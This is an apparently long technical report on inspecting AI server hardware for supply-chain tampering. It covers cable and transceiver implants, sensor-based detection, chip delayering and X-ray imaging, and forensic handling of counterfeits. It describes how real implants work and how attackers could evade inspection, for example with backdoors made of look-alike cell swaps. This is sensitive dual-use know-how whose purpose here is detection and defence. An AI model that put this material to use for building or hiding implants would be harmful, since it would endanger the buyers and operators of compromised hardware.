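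Firmware can change a machine's clock, voltage and fan speed. A fan's power rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so speeding up a 20-watt fan by 5 percent adds about 3 watts. If two machines run different firmware, a difference in their measurements may therefore come from the firmware rather than from tampering. It is best to install the same verified firmware on both, fix their clocks and fan speeds, and wait for temperatures to settle. Alternating measurements between the two machines also helps to separate a real difference from a gradual change in the room.

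Chowdhury and colleagues installed malicious software on one of three matching boards. Before that, the board's temperature measure was 8.5 and 4.9 percent lower than those of the other two. Afterward, it was 47.4 and 53.3 percent higher. They also found that a heavy load can hide heat from malicious activity, since the difference was clearer at 1 GHz than at 1.5 GHz, where the processor was already hot. The malicious software kept the processor busy, so a tiny implant would probably have a much smaller effect.

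### The server's own sensors

Servers already measure many temperatures, voltages and currents to control their fans and protect their parts. These readings cost nothing extra, and a buyer can collect them from thousands of machines. But a GPU power sensor accurate to 0.1 percent could still be off by 1 watt at full load, which is about 67 times the power of a 15 mW implant. Sensors on supply lines that carry little power are more useful, if the server has them and reports their readings in small enough steps.

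The processor can also count events such as failed attempts to find data in its fast cache memory. In one of Chowdhury and colleagues' tests, malicious code that kept emptying the cache raised a count of these failures from about 60 to more than 3,000. Their alarm threshold was a 20 percent difference, but the two boards without that code also differed by about 20 percent on some counts, so a subtler change could easily have been lost in normal variation.

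Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the measurements are trustworthy. This is risky when the BMC collects them, because an attacker who controls the BMC can report whatever values the inspector expects. Processor counts and GPU readings also pass through software that an attacker might control.

An inspector who suspects an implant should therefore use a separate meter, preferably on the supply nearest the suspected target. Many voltage regulators already have a small resistor for measuring current, and the inspector can measure the voltage across it without soldering anything to the board. The built-in readings are still useful for choosing which machines to examine, though they are more likely to reveal a swapped GPU module or a processor doing unexplained work than to reveal a chip drawing a few milliwatts.

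## Checking cables, connectors and optical transceivers

An attacker can reach a server through a cable or connector even if every board inside is genuine. Cables, connectors and optical transceivers (modules that convert electrical signals to light and back) need their own check because buyers often order them separately from the machines. A server's seals, photographs and component list don't cover a cable from another supplier. Technicians also replace these parts throughout a machine's life, and anyone who gets into the room can swap most of them in seconds.

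A fiber link normally has a transceiver at each end, so a cluster with 10,000 such links has 20,000 transceivers to check. But transceivers are small and easy to remove, so the inspector can X-ray one, take it apart or throw it away without risking an expensive server.

### What is inside them

The simplest high-speed cables are passive copper cables. NVIDIA describes its passive cables as having no active components, although the plugs of such cables usually hold a small memory chip that identifies them. Fast signals fade quickly in copper, so longer cables have chips in their plugs to restore the signal. According to NVIDIA's *800Gbps XDR 200G-PAM4 Transceivers, Copper Cables and Fiber Parts List*, linear active cables contain an amplifier, and active electrical cables contain digital signal processors. An amplifier boosts the signal without interpreting it, whereas a signal processor recovers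 the bits and sends on a clean copy, so an attacker who controlled the processor would have access to all the traffic.

A pluggable optical transceiver contains a signal processor, which cleans up the electrical signal from the switch, and a driver chip, which uses that signal to vary the light from a laser. A light sensor and an amplifier handle the incoming signal. A memory stores the module's maker, model and serial number, and a microcontroller supervises the other parts. In the module described in NVIDIA's *MMS4X00-NM-HGX 800Gbps Twin-port OSFP 2x400Gb/s InfiniBand and Ethernet Single Mode 2xDR4 500m*, the microcontroller monitors voltage, temperature, laser current and light levels, and the switch can send it new firmware. The signal processors are sophisticated chips, and Credo's *Cardinal 800* (2026) describes one for 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules that is made on a 3-nanometer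 process.

The inspector has to confirm that a transceiver contains the right processor running the right firmware, because finding a processor or rewritable memory there is not a sign of tampering.

### Implants in plugs, sockets and cables

The leaked NSA catalog included several connector implants. *COTTONMOUTH-I* (Schneier, 2014) reproduces the entry for a USB plug that concealed a small computer, a USB hub and a radio. The plug could load malicious software onto the computer it was plugged into, and it gave the agency a wireless route into networks with no outside connection. The computer module was smaller than a penny. The catalog offered 50 units for $1,015,000, or $20,300 each.

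A similar device now costs far less. The O.MG cable, which the security researcher Mike Grover created for testing and training, starts at $119.99, according to Tom's Hardware's *USB-C cable CT scan reveals sinister active electronics*. Its electronics fit inside an ordinary-looking USB-C plug. It can record keystrokes, type commands and give an attacker wireless remote access, according to CyberInsider's *O.MG Cable Scan Is a Wake-Up Call for Hardware Security*.

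Crypto Museum's *FIREWALK* describes another NSA implant, hidden in a socket that combined an Ethernet port with two USB ports. The implant intercepted gigabit Ethernet traffic in both directions, sent it out by radio and could insert packets into the network. Such a socket is soldered to the board, so replacing the cables would not remove the implant.

A 2018 report of a similar implant is much less certain. According to DV Hardware, Yossi Appleboum of the security firm Sepio Systems described a tiny computer in a server's Ethernet connector. He said the connector had metal sides instead of plastic ones to carry away heat. Supermicro said it had no knowledge of any unauthorized components. NCC Group's *Much Ado About Hardware Implants* concludes that the published reports lacked the technical detail needed to reconstruct such an attack. Metal sides are weak evidence because ordinary shielded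 Ethernet sockets also have them.

An implant can also work without a computer, a transmitter or a power supply. *Reflecthernet* (Granier, Davy and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from four parts, each no more than about 2 mm long, and hidden in an Ethernet cable. The parts change how the cable reflects radio waves as data passes through it. A nearby attacker transmits a radio signal at the cable and works out the data from the reflection. In an office, the researchers recovered nearly all the data from 3 meters away. The NSA catalog had listed a $30 implant for video cables that worked on the same principle.

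The Reflecthernet implant reads traffic in only one direction, on links that run at 100 megabits per second. An attacker can force a gigabit link down to that speed by disabling some of the cable's wires, but software at both ends can detect the change. Checking that every management port runs at its expected speed takes very little effort. Encrypting the management traffic would make the intercepted data much less useful.

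### Transceivers that contain computers

Some companies openly sell transceivers with a computer inside. The blog post *Ghost in the ethernet optic* (benjojo, 2022) describes a gigabit module, bought for about $150, that ran Linux on a processor comparable to a first-generation Raspberry Pi. Its owner could set it to copy selected packets to the internal computer or, with more expensive software, to a remote address. The module was noticeably longer than a standard one, and its case reached 55 to 60°C.

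In *FlexSFP*, Tulumello, Rivitti and colleagues (2025) put a programmable chip in a standard-format 10-gigabit module. Their test program rewrote the source addresses of outgoing packets at full speed. They intend such modules for firewalls and network monitoring, and Microchip's *Smart Enhanced SFP* promotes similar ones for filtering data in high-security networks. But an attacker could use the same hardware to alter traffic. Tulumello and colleagues estimate each module would cost $250 to $300 to make, compared with about $10 for an ordinary one.

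### Management ports and GPU links

All these devices work on links far slower than those between GPU servers. The table compares the devices whose link speed is known with NVIDIA's 800-gigabit module, which connects Rubin servers to switches.

| Device | Hidden in | Link speed |
|---|---|---|
| COTTONMOUTH-I | USB plug | 12 megabits per second |
| Reflecthernet | Ethernet cable | 100 megabits per second |
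| FIREWALK | Ethernet socket | 1 gigabit per second |
| benjojo's module | Optical transceiver | 1 gigabit per second |
| FlexSFP | Optical transceiver | 10 gigabits per second |
| NVIDIA's module, for comparison | – | 800 gigabits per second |

As with implants on boards, an attacker can take control of a server without tampering with its high-speed links. A USB or management port can give access to the BMC or the operating system, so an inspector with limited time should start with the cables and adapters in those ports.

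The fast links carry the data that GPUs exchange, which could include pieces of a model's weights. Recording all of it is impractical, since an 800-gigabit-per-second link can carry 360 terabytes per hour. The computer inside benjojo's module could handle only 125 megabits per second, or 1/6,400 of that rate. A spy would have to select a small part of the traffic and find a way to send it out. The most practical place to do this is probably the signal processor already in the module, through altered firmware or a modified chip.

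Besides its fast data link, a transceiver has a slow connection that the switch's processor uses to read the module's identity and temperature. A malicious module might send data over this slow connection to exploit a flaw in the switch's software, without affecting the GPU traffic.

### Weighing and X-raying samples

Weighing is quick, but few implants are heavy enough to stand out. A chip package 5 mm square and 1 mm thick weighs roughly 50 milligrams. If a cable weighs 50 grams per meter, cutting it one millimeter shorter would offset the chip's weight. Weighing makes more sense for transceivers, whose dimensions vary less, although an attacker could remove a little metal from the housing to compensate.

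X-rays are much more informative, and these parts suit CT far better than a server board does. A typical 800-gigabit module is about 23 mm wide and 10 cm long. At 12 micrometers per voxel, a detector 3,000 pixels wide would cover it in three tiles, compared with 96 for the 16-layer board Sandia scanned. The metal housing and cooling fins will spoil parts of the image, but an inspector can open the housing of a sample module that won't go into service.

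The scanner manufacturer Lumafield has published a CT scan of an O.MG cable. The antenna and microcontroller were easy to spot. Tom's Hardware reports that a second piece of silicon, stacked with the microcontroller, was practically invisible in an ordinary two-dimensional X-ray. The CT scan revealed a second set of tiny wires leading to it, but only after the operator adjusted the display settings. The antenna alone would have been enough to reject this cable, but an implant that communicated through the cable's own wires would not need one.

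Lumafield scanned only one cable and knew what it had bought, so the scan demonstrates what CT can show but does not give a detection rate. False alarms are also likely if the inspector lacks a reference for the exact model, because ordinary cables differ inside. In Lumafield's *USB-C head-to-head comparison* (2023), Apple's $129 cable had a ten-layer circuit board in its plug, a $5.59 cable had no board, and a third cable had 24 pins, half of them unconnected for no obvious reason.

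Reflectometry could help detect tampering in passive cables. The Reflecthernet parts bridge the two wires of a pair and, judging by their electrical values, would reflect at most about 4 percent of a test pulse. A very weak pulse might not switch them on, so the test could miss them. The published error rates for reflectometry, such as those for DIVOT, come from lines on circuit boards, but a long cable that people bend and move may give less consistent readings.

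### Identification data and firmware

The inspector can read each module's model and serial number through the switch and compare them with the supplier's list. This catches shipping mistakes and careless counterfeits but does little against a competent attacker, because the data is stored in rewritable memory. Sellers of compatible transceivers routinely program their modules with the codes a particular brand of switch expects. A duplicate serial number is still a warning, since two genuine modules should not share one.

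An inspector can check a module's firmware by calculating its hash, a short code that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes. The inspector then compares this with the manufacturer's hash, if the manufacturer will supply one. If the module itself supplies the firmware or the hash, however, malicious firmware can return the expected result. The inspector can avoid this by opening a sample module and reading its memory chip directly.

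The inspector also has to read the whole memory. FlexSFP can store several chip designs and switch between them, so a similar implant could keep a clean design alongside a malicious one. A complete match shows that the stored firmware is genuine, but it doesn't show that the chips running it are genuine.

### Power, light and delay

Tulumello and colleagues measured a network adapter's power draw at 3.800 watts with no module, 4.693 watts with an ordinary module carrying full traffic, and 5.320 watts with FlexSFP, a programmable module. After subtracting the adapter's own 3.800 watts, FlexSFP used about 0.63 watts, or 70 percent, more than the ordinary module. This difference should be easy to detect if genuine modules are reasonably consistent, but the researchers did not report how much ordinary modules vary.

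The same 0.63 watts would be only about 4 percent of the 15-watt maximum NVIDIA lists for its 800-gigabit module. A chip that processed traffic at 800 gigabits per second would probably need much more power, but one that only misused the slow management connection could need just a few milliwatts, and altered firmware might not change the power draw. Measuring power draw is a better test for passive cables, which should use almost none, though it would miss an implant like Reflecthernet that needs no power.

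A drop in received optical power can reveal a tap on the fiber. If a tap diverts 10 percent of the light, the far end receives 0.46 decibels less. Dust on a connector can cause a similar loss. Manufacturers commonly guarantee a transceiver's built-in power readings only to within about 3 decibels, so the inspector should use a separate meter or watch for sudden changes on the same link. Neither approach is likely to expose an implant inside a transceiver, because the transceiver's laser produces a new signal at normal strength.

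A delay test can expose an implant that processes traffic before passing it on, but not one that only copies it. FlexSFP's chip runs at 156.25 MHz, so each clock cycle takes 6.4 nanoseconds, about the time light takes to travel 1.3 meters through fiber. Ten cycles of processing would add as much delay as 13 meters of fiber, which should be measurable on a link of known length. Tulumello and colleagues left measuring the actual delay for future work. Genuine signal processors also add delay, which may differ between models or firmware versions, so the inspector should compare modules of the same model and firmware version.

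### Cable-free trays

Vera Rubin's compute trays use a midplane instead of loose cables, so there are fewer parts for someone to swap during shipping or servicing, and a stray cable inside a tray is suspicious. But the midplane carries the signals that used to run through cables, so an attacker at the factory could alter those signals by changing the board.

A midplane is harder to inspect than cables. A buyer who distrusts a cable can replace it with one from another supplier, but a replacement midplane will probably come from the same supply chain as the original. A cable plug is also small enough for a detailed CT scan, while the midplane may be too thick for one. The tray's connectors, the copper spine behind the trays, and all the network and management cables outside the rack still need checking.

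### Co-packaged optics

With co-packaged optics, a photonic engine in the switching chip's package converts between electricity and light. In NVIDIA's design, the engine sits next to the chip, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Debuts as the World First 200G Co-Packaged Optics*. A 1.6-terabit link needs two lasers instead of eight. Sun, an engineer, says such a link uses 9 watts, down from 30 with pluggable modules.

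In NVIDIA's co-packaged optics, the lasers remain in separate modules that technicians can replace on site, as BrainAI Pro's *How Industry Collaboration Fosters NVIDIA Co-Packaged Optics* (2025) notes. These modules supply steady light, and the photonic engine adds the data. Someone who swapped a laser module could disrupt a link by dimming the light, but would not get access to the traffic, which does pass through an ordinary transceiver. Co-packaging therefore removes one of the easiest opportunities for interdiction.

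Co-packaged optics do not remove the opportunity for seeding. SemiAnalysis' *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* covers separate suppliers for the lasers, laser modules, fiber assemblies and connectors, and the photonic engines have a supply chain too. A buyer cannot unplug an engine to weigh it, measure its power alone or scan it away from the dense metal around the switching chip. If an engine looks suspicious, the buyer may have to replace the whole switch assembly, and examining the engine closely would mean destroying an expensive package.

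## Taking chips apart to verify them

Photographs, board X-rays and power measurements reveal little about the circuits inside a chip. An electron microscope can show individual transistors, but the inspector has to destroy the chip to reach them. The inspector therefore takes apart a few chips and uses the results as evidence about the rest.

### The right part or the right logic

An inspector may open a chip to check that it is the part named on its label, or to check that nobody altered its logic. The first check is much easier. Once the package is off, an ordinary microscope shows the size of the die (the piece of silicon inside), any markings on it and the arrangement of its large blocks. By comparing these with a genuine part, the inspector can detect a relabeled cheaper chip or a different design. A recycled chip sold as new would pass this check, because its silicon is genuine.

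The engineer Andrew Huang has developed a way to use infrared light to see the silicon inside some packaged chips without opening them. According to the news report *Researchers Spot Silicon-Level Hardware Trojans in Chips*, the method lacks the resolution to examine individual logic cells.

Checking the logic requires that resolution. Designers build most digital logic from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits for simple operations such as AND and OR. A foundry's library typically contains hundreds of types. Filler cells, which do no computing, occupy the gaps between the working cells. An attacker could put a working cell where a filler should be, or replace one working cell with another of the same size. Either change could affect less than a square micrometer of silicon.

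### Preparing and photographing the chip

The first step is decapsulation, or removing the package. *SoK: From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on recovering circuits from hardware. It reports that laboratories usually dissolve plastic packages with acid, and that a milling machine can remove the metal lid that covers several dies in an advanced package.

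The laboratory can then delayer the die, which means removing one layer at a time from the top, where the wiring is. Technicians use chemical etching, polishing or ion beams, and photograph each layer before removing the next. They often cut through a spare chip first to learn how thick the layers are. They have to keep the surface flat and stop at the right depth, because a mistake permanently destroys part of the circuit. Perfect results therefore require several samples of the same chip.

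Imaging the chip from the back is quicker. The transistors are at the bottom of the die, so removing the silicon beneath them exposes every cell in a single layer. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) did this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* with a milling machine and then a chemical etch. Large GPUs usually sit face down in their packages, so the back of the silicon is under the lid, where it is easy to reach. These images do not show the wiring layers above the cells, so inspectors would probably miss an attack that only rerouted a wire.

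A scanning electron microscope (SEM) sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface and builds an image from the electrons that come back. Each image covers a tiny area, so the microscope takes thousands of overlapping tiles. Stitching software first aligns neighboring tiles by their overlaps, then adjusts many tiles at once so that small errors don't build up across the chip.

### Matching cells to the layout

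The layout file lists the position and type of every cell. Software has to flip the layout to match an image taken from the back, then rotate and scale it. Puschner and colleagues needed a transformation that fits all four corners separately, because stitching errors had made their combined image slightly trapezoidal. In emsec's *ChipSuite*, the software the team released, the user also checks about every fifth tile and corrects any remaining offset.

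The software then cuts out the image of each cell. If the layout lists the cell as a filler, the software looks for vias, tiny vertical connections that appear as bright spots. Fillers should have almost none. For a working cell, it uses template matching, which measures how closely the image resembles another cell of the same type on the same chip. If two types look alike, the software can compare only the pattern of vias.

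Taking the template from the chip itself can help avoid false alarms. According to an article from ASM International, comparing microscope images with an ideal layout can cause them because the layout doesn't include variation from manufacturing and imaging.

### Forty changes among 3.4 million cells

Puschner and colleagues tested the whole procedure on four chips, made with processes from 90 to 28 nanometers (nm). These figures are labels for generations of manufacturing technology, and a smaller figure means finer features. A red team made ten changes per chip, and a blue team had to find them without knowing where they were.

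Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the red team changed the layout files because the finished chips could not be altered. If the file lists a filler where the chip has a working cell, the comparison shows the same mismatch as if a foundry had added that cell. Each file contained four changes that imitated added cells and six that imitated replaced ones.

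| Process | Cells | Area imaged | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.089 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.848 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.052 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.962 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

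The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. There were 517 false alarms, about one per 6,600 cells, which is few enough for a person to review. The software took another two to five hours per chip.

This evidence is much stronger than that from most board experiments, because the searchers did not know where the changes were and the chips were real ones made with commercial processes. But six replaced cells per chip are too few to give a reliable detection rate for any one process. The red team also placed its changes at random, whereas an attacker would choose cells that are hard to tell apart.

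Dirt caused some of the false alarms. The team counted 161 cells affected by debris or dust, and on the 28 nm chip one speck or hair could cover a whole row of cells. A reviewer can recognize dust but can't see what is under it, so checking those cells may require a second chip. Becker, one of the researchers, recommends working in a clean room and using microscopes designed for photographing chips.

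### Cells that look alike

It was unclear whether the three misses came from poor images or from cells that actually look the same. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, used the same images to find out. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias, then combined up to 50 examples of each cell type, keeping only the vias that appeared in most of them. This removed nearly all the random noise.

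They scored the similarity of two types as the number of matching vias divided by the total number. In one example, 12 of 16 vias matched, for a score of 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

The software looks for tampering by comparing each cell with the pattern for its claimed type and the patterns for other types. It raises an alarm only if another type fits clearly better. A stray bright spot usually makes the cell fit every type less well, so it seldom causes a false alarm.

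This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the earlier method missed. Dorschel and colleagues did not retest the 16 added cells. The table compares false alarms for replaced cells only.

| Process | Puschner and colleagues | Dorschel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 343 | 91 |

The paper's text claims fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, but these figures show a reduction on only two. On the 65 nm chip, the software mistook bright flaws in the images for vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using the two methods together, because template matching works well on such images.

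More worryingly, they found that some cells with different functions have identical via patterns. There were five such pairs in the 28 nm library and one each in the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries. In most pairs, the cells do opposite things, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which turns a one into a zero. When the researchers tested what would happen if someone swapped the cells in these pairs, their method missed most or all of the swaps. They also designed, but did not manufacture, processors with a backdoor made entirely of swaps between look-alike cells.

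Sharper images of the same kind would not distinguish cells whose visible features are identical. Some microscope techniques can reveal differences in doping, the impurities that determine how silicon conducts, but applying them to a whole die would be very expensive. Cells may also be harder to tell apart in newer processes. The average similarity between different cell types was about 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 at 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues expect this trend to continue, although they have only one library from each generation.

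Dorschel and colleagues propose that chip designers avoid both cells in every look-alike pair. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would look different from the cell it replaced. At 28 nm, this meant excluding nine cell types. The test processor grew by 0.013 percent, and its timing and power changed by less than 0.05 percent. The researchers also ask foundries to give every cell type a distinct via pattern.

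The remedy is cheap, but the designer has to apply it before manufacture, so a buyer can only ask whether that was done. It also covers only swaps between cells from the same library. A foundry could still change a cell's behavior by altering the doping inside it, without moving a via.

### From one square millimeter to a GPU

The die of NVIDIA's H100, a GPU introduced in 2022, measures 814 mm², which is 846 times the area Puschner and colleagues photographed on the 28 nm chip. Photographing that 0.962 mm² took 36 hours. At the same rate, the whole H100 die would take one microscope about 30,500 hours, or three and a half years. A Rubin GPU has two large dies, which would roughly double the time.

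This estimate is rough because the microscope's settings mattered as much as the process. The 65 nm chip took 12 hours per square millimeter and the 40 nm chip took 50, so the same die could take from 14 months to almost five years. Preparation would add time, and keeping a die this large flat while removing the silicon would be harder than with a small one.

Twenty microscopes could do the work in about two months, but they could not all examine one die at once. The laboratory would have to cut up the die, or divide the work among several chips and assume that they were identical. Microscopes with many beams avoid this problem. If 61 beams each worked as fast as the original one, the imaging would take three weeks, but resolving features half the size takes about four times as many pixels, which would increase the time to 12 weeks.

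Reviewing the alarms could take longer than the imaging. At the rate Puschner and colleagues recorded at 28 nm, a die of 814 mm² would produce about 300,000 false alarms. Dorschel and colleagues' rate would produce about 77,000, which would take one person 32 working weeks to review at one minute each. A GPU packs more cells into each square millimeter than the chips in these studies, so the true number would probably be higher.

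No published work shows that the comparison would succeed on such a chip. NVIDIA's recent GPUs use FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin of silicon. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers that tried to recover circuits from chips of this type, and none for chips with the gate-all-around transistors that have started to replace FinFETs. Of the 187 papers in their review, 30 came with published tools or data, and the reviewers could reproduce the main results of only seven.

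The high-bandwidth memory beside the GPU is another obstacle. Each stack consists of memory dies on top of a logic die. Eight stacks, each with 12 memory dies and a logic die, would add 104 dies to the package. Reaching a die in the middle of a stack means grinding away or separating those above it. The cell comparison also does not apply directly to memory, because Puschner and colleagues tested only areas made of standard cells.

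The laboratory could examine part of the GPU instead. Examining one percent of the die would take about 13 days, and the designer could identify the blocks that control access or hold secret keys. The other 99 percent would remain unchecked, and an attacker might know which blocks inspectors tend to choose.

Smaller chips are more practical to verify this way. A BMC with a 25 mm² die made at 28 nm would take 39 days at the same rate, and destroying one costs far less than destroying a GPU. Attackers are also likely to target the BMC, so it is probably the better chip to start with.

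### Who has the layout

A buyer normally can't get a chip's layout, just as with a board's design files, so a company that buys NVIDIA's GPUs can't make the comparison without NVIDIA's help.

The designer may not have to reveal much. The team's public dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, includes only the outline of each cell and an anonymous code for its type, and leaves out the wiring. The released software works with these reduced files, so a GPU designer could give similar files to an independent laboratory. Even a map of cell positions could help a competitor, though, so the designer might agree only under strict confidentiality.

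Without a layout, the laboratory can still compare images of two chips, but as with any golden sample, it can miss tampering if an attacker has seeded the reference chip too. Puschner and colleagues also assume that the layout itself is clean, so their method would not find a backdoor added during design.

### Imaging a chip with X-rays

Scientists can also map a chip's wiring with X-rays without destroying the sample, but commercial laboratory machines are too coarse to distinguish the smallest wires. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) puts their typical resolution at 300 nm to 1 micrometer.

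Ptychography gives much finer images. It uses a coherent X-ray beam, in which the waves are in step. The chip's wiring scatters the waves, which interfere and form a pattern of bright and dark areas on a detector. The operator moves the chip slightly between exposures so that the illuminated spots overlap. Each point in the chip then affects several patterns, and software computes the structure that would have produced them all.

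Levi and Aeppli's team first tried this on a $50 Intel processor (*The Naked Chip*, 2022). They cut out a pillar 10 micrometers wide because their X-rays could not get through a whole chip from the side. They later switched to laminography, tilting the chip as is done with circuit boards. *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom* (Holler, Odstrcil and Guizar-Sicairos, 2019) reports using laminography on 16 nm FinFET chips, both to image a whole chip volume and to zoom in on chosen areas.

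In an early test, the researchers put a small flaw in the design file for the lowest wiring layer, much as the red team had altered its layouts. The altered file differed obviously from the X-ray image. The test does not give a detection rate, because it used only one flaw and the researchers knew about it. But it shows that X-rays can check the wiring that images from the back of the chip leave out.

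These scans are even slower than electron microscopy. A square 0.3 mm on a side took 30 hours at a resolution of 500 nm. At 19 nm, an area only 40 micrometers wide took 60 hours. If that area was square, scanning an 814 mm² die at that rate would take about 3,500 years, a thousand times as long as with the electron microscope.

The scanning speed depends mainly on the brightness of the X-ray source. Ptychography normally needs a synchrotron, a large ring-shaped particle accelerator, and few of these exist. Levi and Aeppli expect better sources and optics eventually to deliver 10,000 times as many X-rays. If scans sped up by the same factor, scanning the die would take about four months. According to Holler (2026), the Swiss synchrotron that the team used has since had a major upgrade, and its imaging station has new optics.

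Resolution has improved faster than coverage. In 2024 the Swiss group and its partners imaged part of a modern commercial chip at 4 nm, a record at the time. The sample, cut from the chip with an ion beam, was less than 5 micrometers across, according to EPFL's *X-ray world record*. The previous limit was about 15 nm, which Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* describes as too coarse to capture the transistors in modern chips. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that X-ray methods are still too slow for large-scale chip inspection.

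A buyer should not expect a working GPU back after these tests, even though researchers call the methods non-destructive. The X-rays in Levi and Aeppli's experiments penetrated only about 30 micrometers, so a die of ordinary thickness would need thinning first. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022) describes a related laboratory method in which preparation stops the chip from working, and uses "non-destructive" to mean that researchers can repeat the measurement. Repeatability is still useful because a second laboratory could check a suspicious result on the same sample, which is impossible after delayering.

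### What one destroyed chip says about the others

A foundry prints its chips through masks, which are plates that carry the pattern for each layer. If someone alters the layout file or a mask, every chip printed from it will have the change. If images of one chip show no alterations, that is good evidence that other chips from the same masks have the correct layout too, though only for changes the images could reveal. The masks for an advanced chip cost millions of dollars, which makes a secret second set expensive, but a government could perhaps afford one.

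A mask for a small chip usually holds many copies of the design, and an attacker could alter just one of them. If there were 20 copies, only one chip in 20 would have the Trojan, and a laboratory that opened one chip would probably miss it. A GPU die of 814 mm² nearly fills the largest area that a standard machine can print at once (858 mm²), so its mask has room for only one copy. In this respect, a single sample is more informative for a large GPU than for a BMC.

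Taking one chip apart gives much weaker evidence about interdiction. Someone who replaces four GPUs in a shipment of 1,000 leaves the other 996 clean, and the laboratory will most likely open one of those. The number of chips to open depends on how many altered ones the buyer is willing to miss, which is part of planning inspections for the whole fleet.

The buyer should choose the samples at random after delivery, because a dishonest supplier could send a clean chip for testing. The samples should cover every design revision and foundry, since these may use different masks. To extend the result to chips that stay in service, the inspector needs a measurement showing that they match the destroyed one. The inspector should therefore record each sample's electrical behavior before opening it, for example with impedance sensors on the chip if it has them. A match would make it unlikely that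 a chip in service is different or heavily altered, but a swap of two or three cells might be too small to measure.

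## Deciding whether an anomaly is tampering

When one of these tests raises an alarm, the inspector has to find the cause without destroying the evidence. Zhu and colleagues call a board that fails their electrical test "untrusted", whether it is malicious, counterfeit or merely suspicious. The alarm may also have an innocent cause, such as a bad measurement or a factory repair.

Proving that a board is counterfeit does not establish whether it contains a Trojan, which can be hard to determine. The security firm F-Secure faced this difficulty when it took apart two fake Cisco switches, an investigation that *The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020) describes in unusual detail.

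### The switches that stopped working

In fall 2019, an IT company upgraded the software on some Cisco Catalyst 2960-X switches, and they stopped working as switches. They displayed a warning that Cisco might not have made or authorized them. Going back to the old software did not help. While negotiating a replacement with the vendor, the company learned that it had bought counterfeits, and its head of security wanted to know whether anyone had compromised the network.

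F-Secure examined two of the fakes. Counterfeit A still had its original software and worked, while the upgrade had disabled Counterfeit B. For comparison, the team had a switch that came from an authorized distributor and that the manufacturer had confirmed was genuine.

### An order that protects the evidence

The inspector should start with steps that are cheap and easy to undo. The table gives a sensible order.

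| Step | Innocent explanation it can rule out | Evidence it may destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the machine | None yet | Data in memory, if someone cuts the power |
| Repeat the measurement | Noise, dirt, poor contact or misalignment | Dust and residue, if someone cleans the board |
| Compare units from the same lot | A change of parts across the whole lot | Seals on the other units |
| Ask the maker | A board revision, approved substitution or recorded repair | The whole machine, if the buyer sends it back |
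| Use a second method | An error peculiar to the first method | Stored data, if the second method uses X-rays |
| Identify the part | An ordinary part in an unfamiliar package | Glue, resin and solder residue |
| Read the firmware | A different official software version | Solder joints, if the chip has to come off |
| Trace the connections | A repair or filter part that carries no data | The part's own memory, if it erases itself when powered |
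| Cut or delayer the part | A genuine chip with missing or wrong markings | The part itself |

### Isolating the machine

If nobody has switched the machine on since delivery, it should stay off. If it is already running, cutting the power erases its working memory. CISA's *ED 25-03*, a September 2025 order about hacked Cisco firewalls, required US agencies to save the memory of their public-facing firewalls for analysis. If the analysis found a compromise, they had to disconnect the firewall from the network but leave it powered on. CISA's *Supplemental Direction ED 25-03* adds that agencies should send the output of certain diagnostic commands to a separate system, preferably an isolated one, before saving the memory.

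Those attackers had changed software and firmware, not hardware, but an implant could also leave traces that exist only in memory. An owner can easily lose such traces by cutting the power. In a later attack on Cisco firewalls, the malicious program could survive an ordinary restart. Pulling out the power cord removes it but can also corrupt the firewall's storage, according to Cisco (2026). FedRAMP (2026), the US program that approves cloud services for government use, required providers to collect logs and check for a compromise before unplugging affected firewalls.

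The inspector should also photograph the machine as found, keep its packaging and seals, and record everyone who handles it. Without that record, a supplier could argue that the buyer's own technicians added the suspicious part.

### Ruling out ordinary causes

A measurement is worth repeating even when the first result looks clear. Cisco told firewall owners to look for a running program with a particular name, then found that a legitimate program of the same name sometimes gets stuck and appears on clean firewalls. It revised its instructions so that the owner runs a routine file check and looks again. An inspector testing a board can remount it, recalibrate the instrument and measure again. It helps if the person repeating the test doesn't know which board gave the anomalous result.

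Comparing a unit with others works best when they are the same revision. F-Secure's genuine switch was version 5, but both fakes carried version 1 labels. Counterfeit A had many more components on its main board than the other two switches, and completely different Ethernet chips, but an older design could explain this. Both fakes also had a different maker's flash memory, and Janushkevich could not say whether this was due to the version or to cheaper parts. A genuine version 1 switch would probably have shown whether the version explained these differences.

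Other differences were harder to explain innocently. The port numbers on the fakes were bright white instead of gray, and the printing was misaligned. A button had a slightly different shape. Inside, both fakes lacked a holographic sticker, and Counterfeit A had soldering residue around its flash chip, although the team could find no record of a repair. A careful person could have seen all this by comparing the fakes with a genuine switch, but the failed upgrade exposed them.

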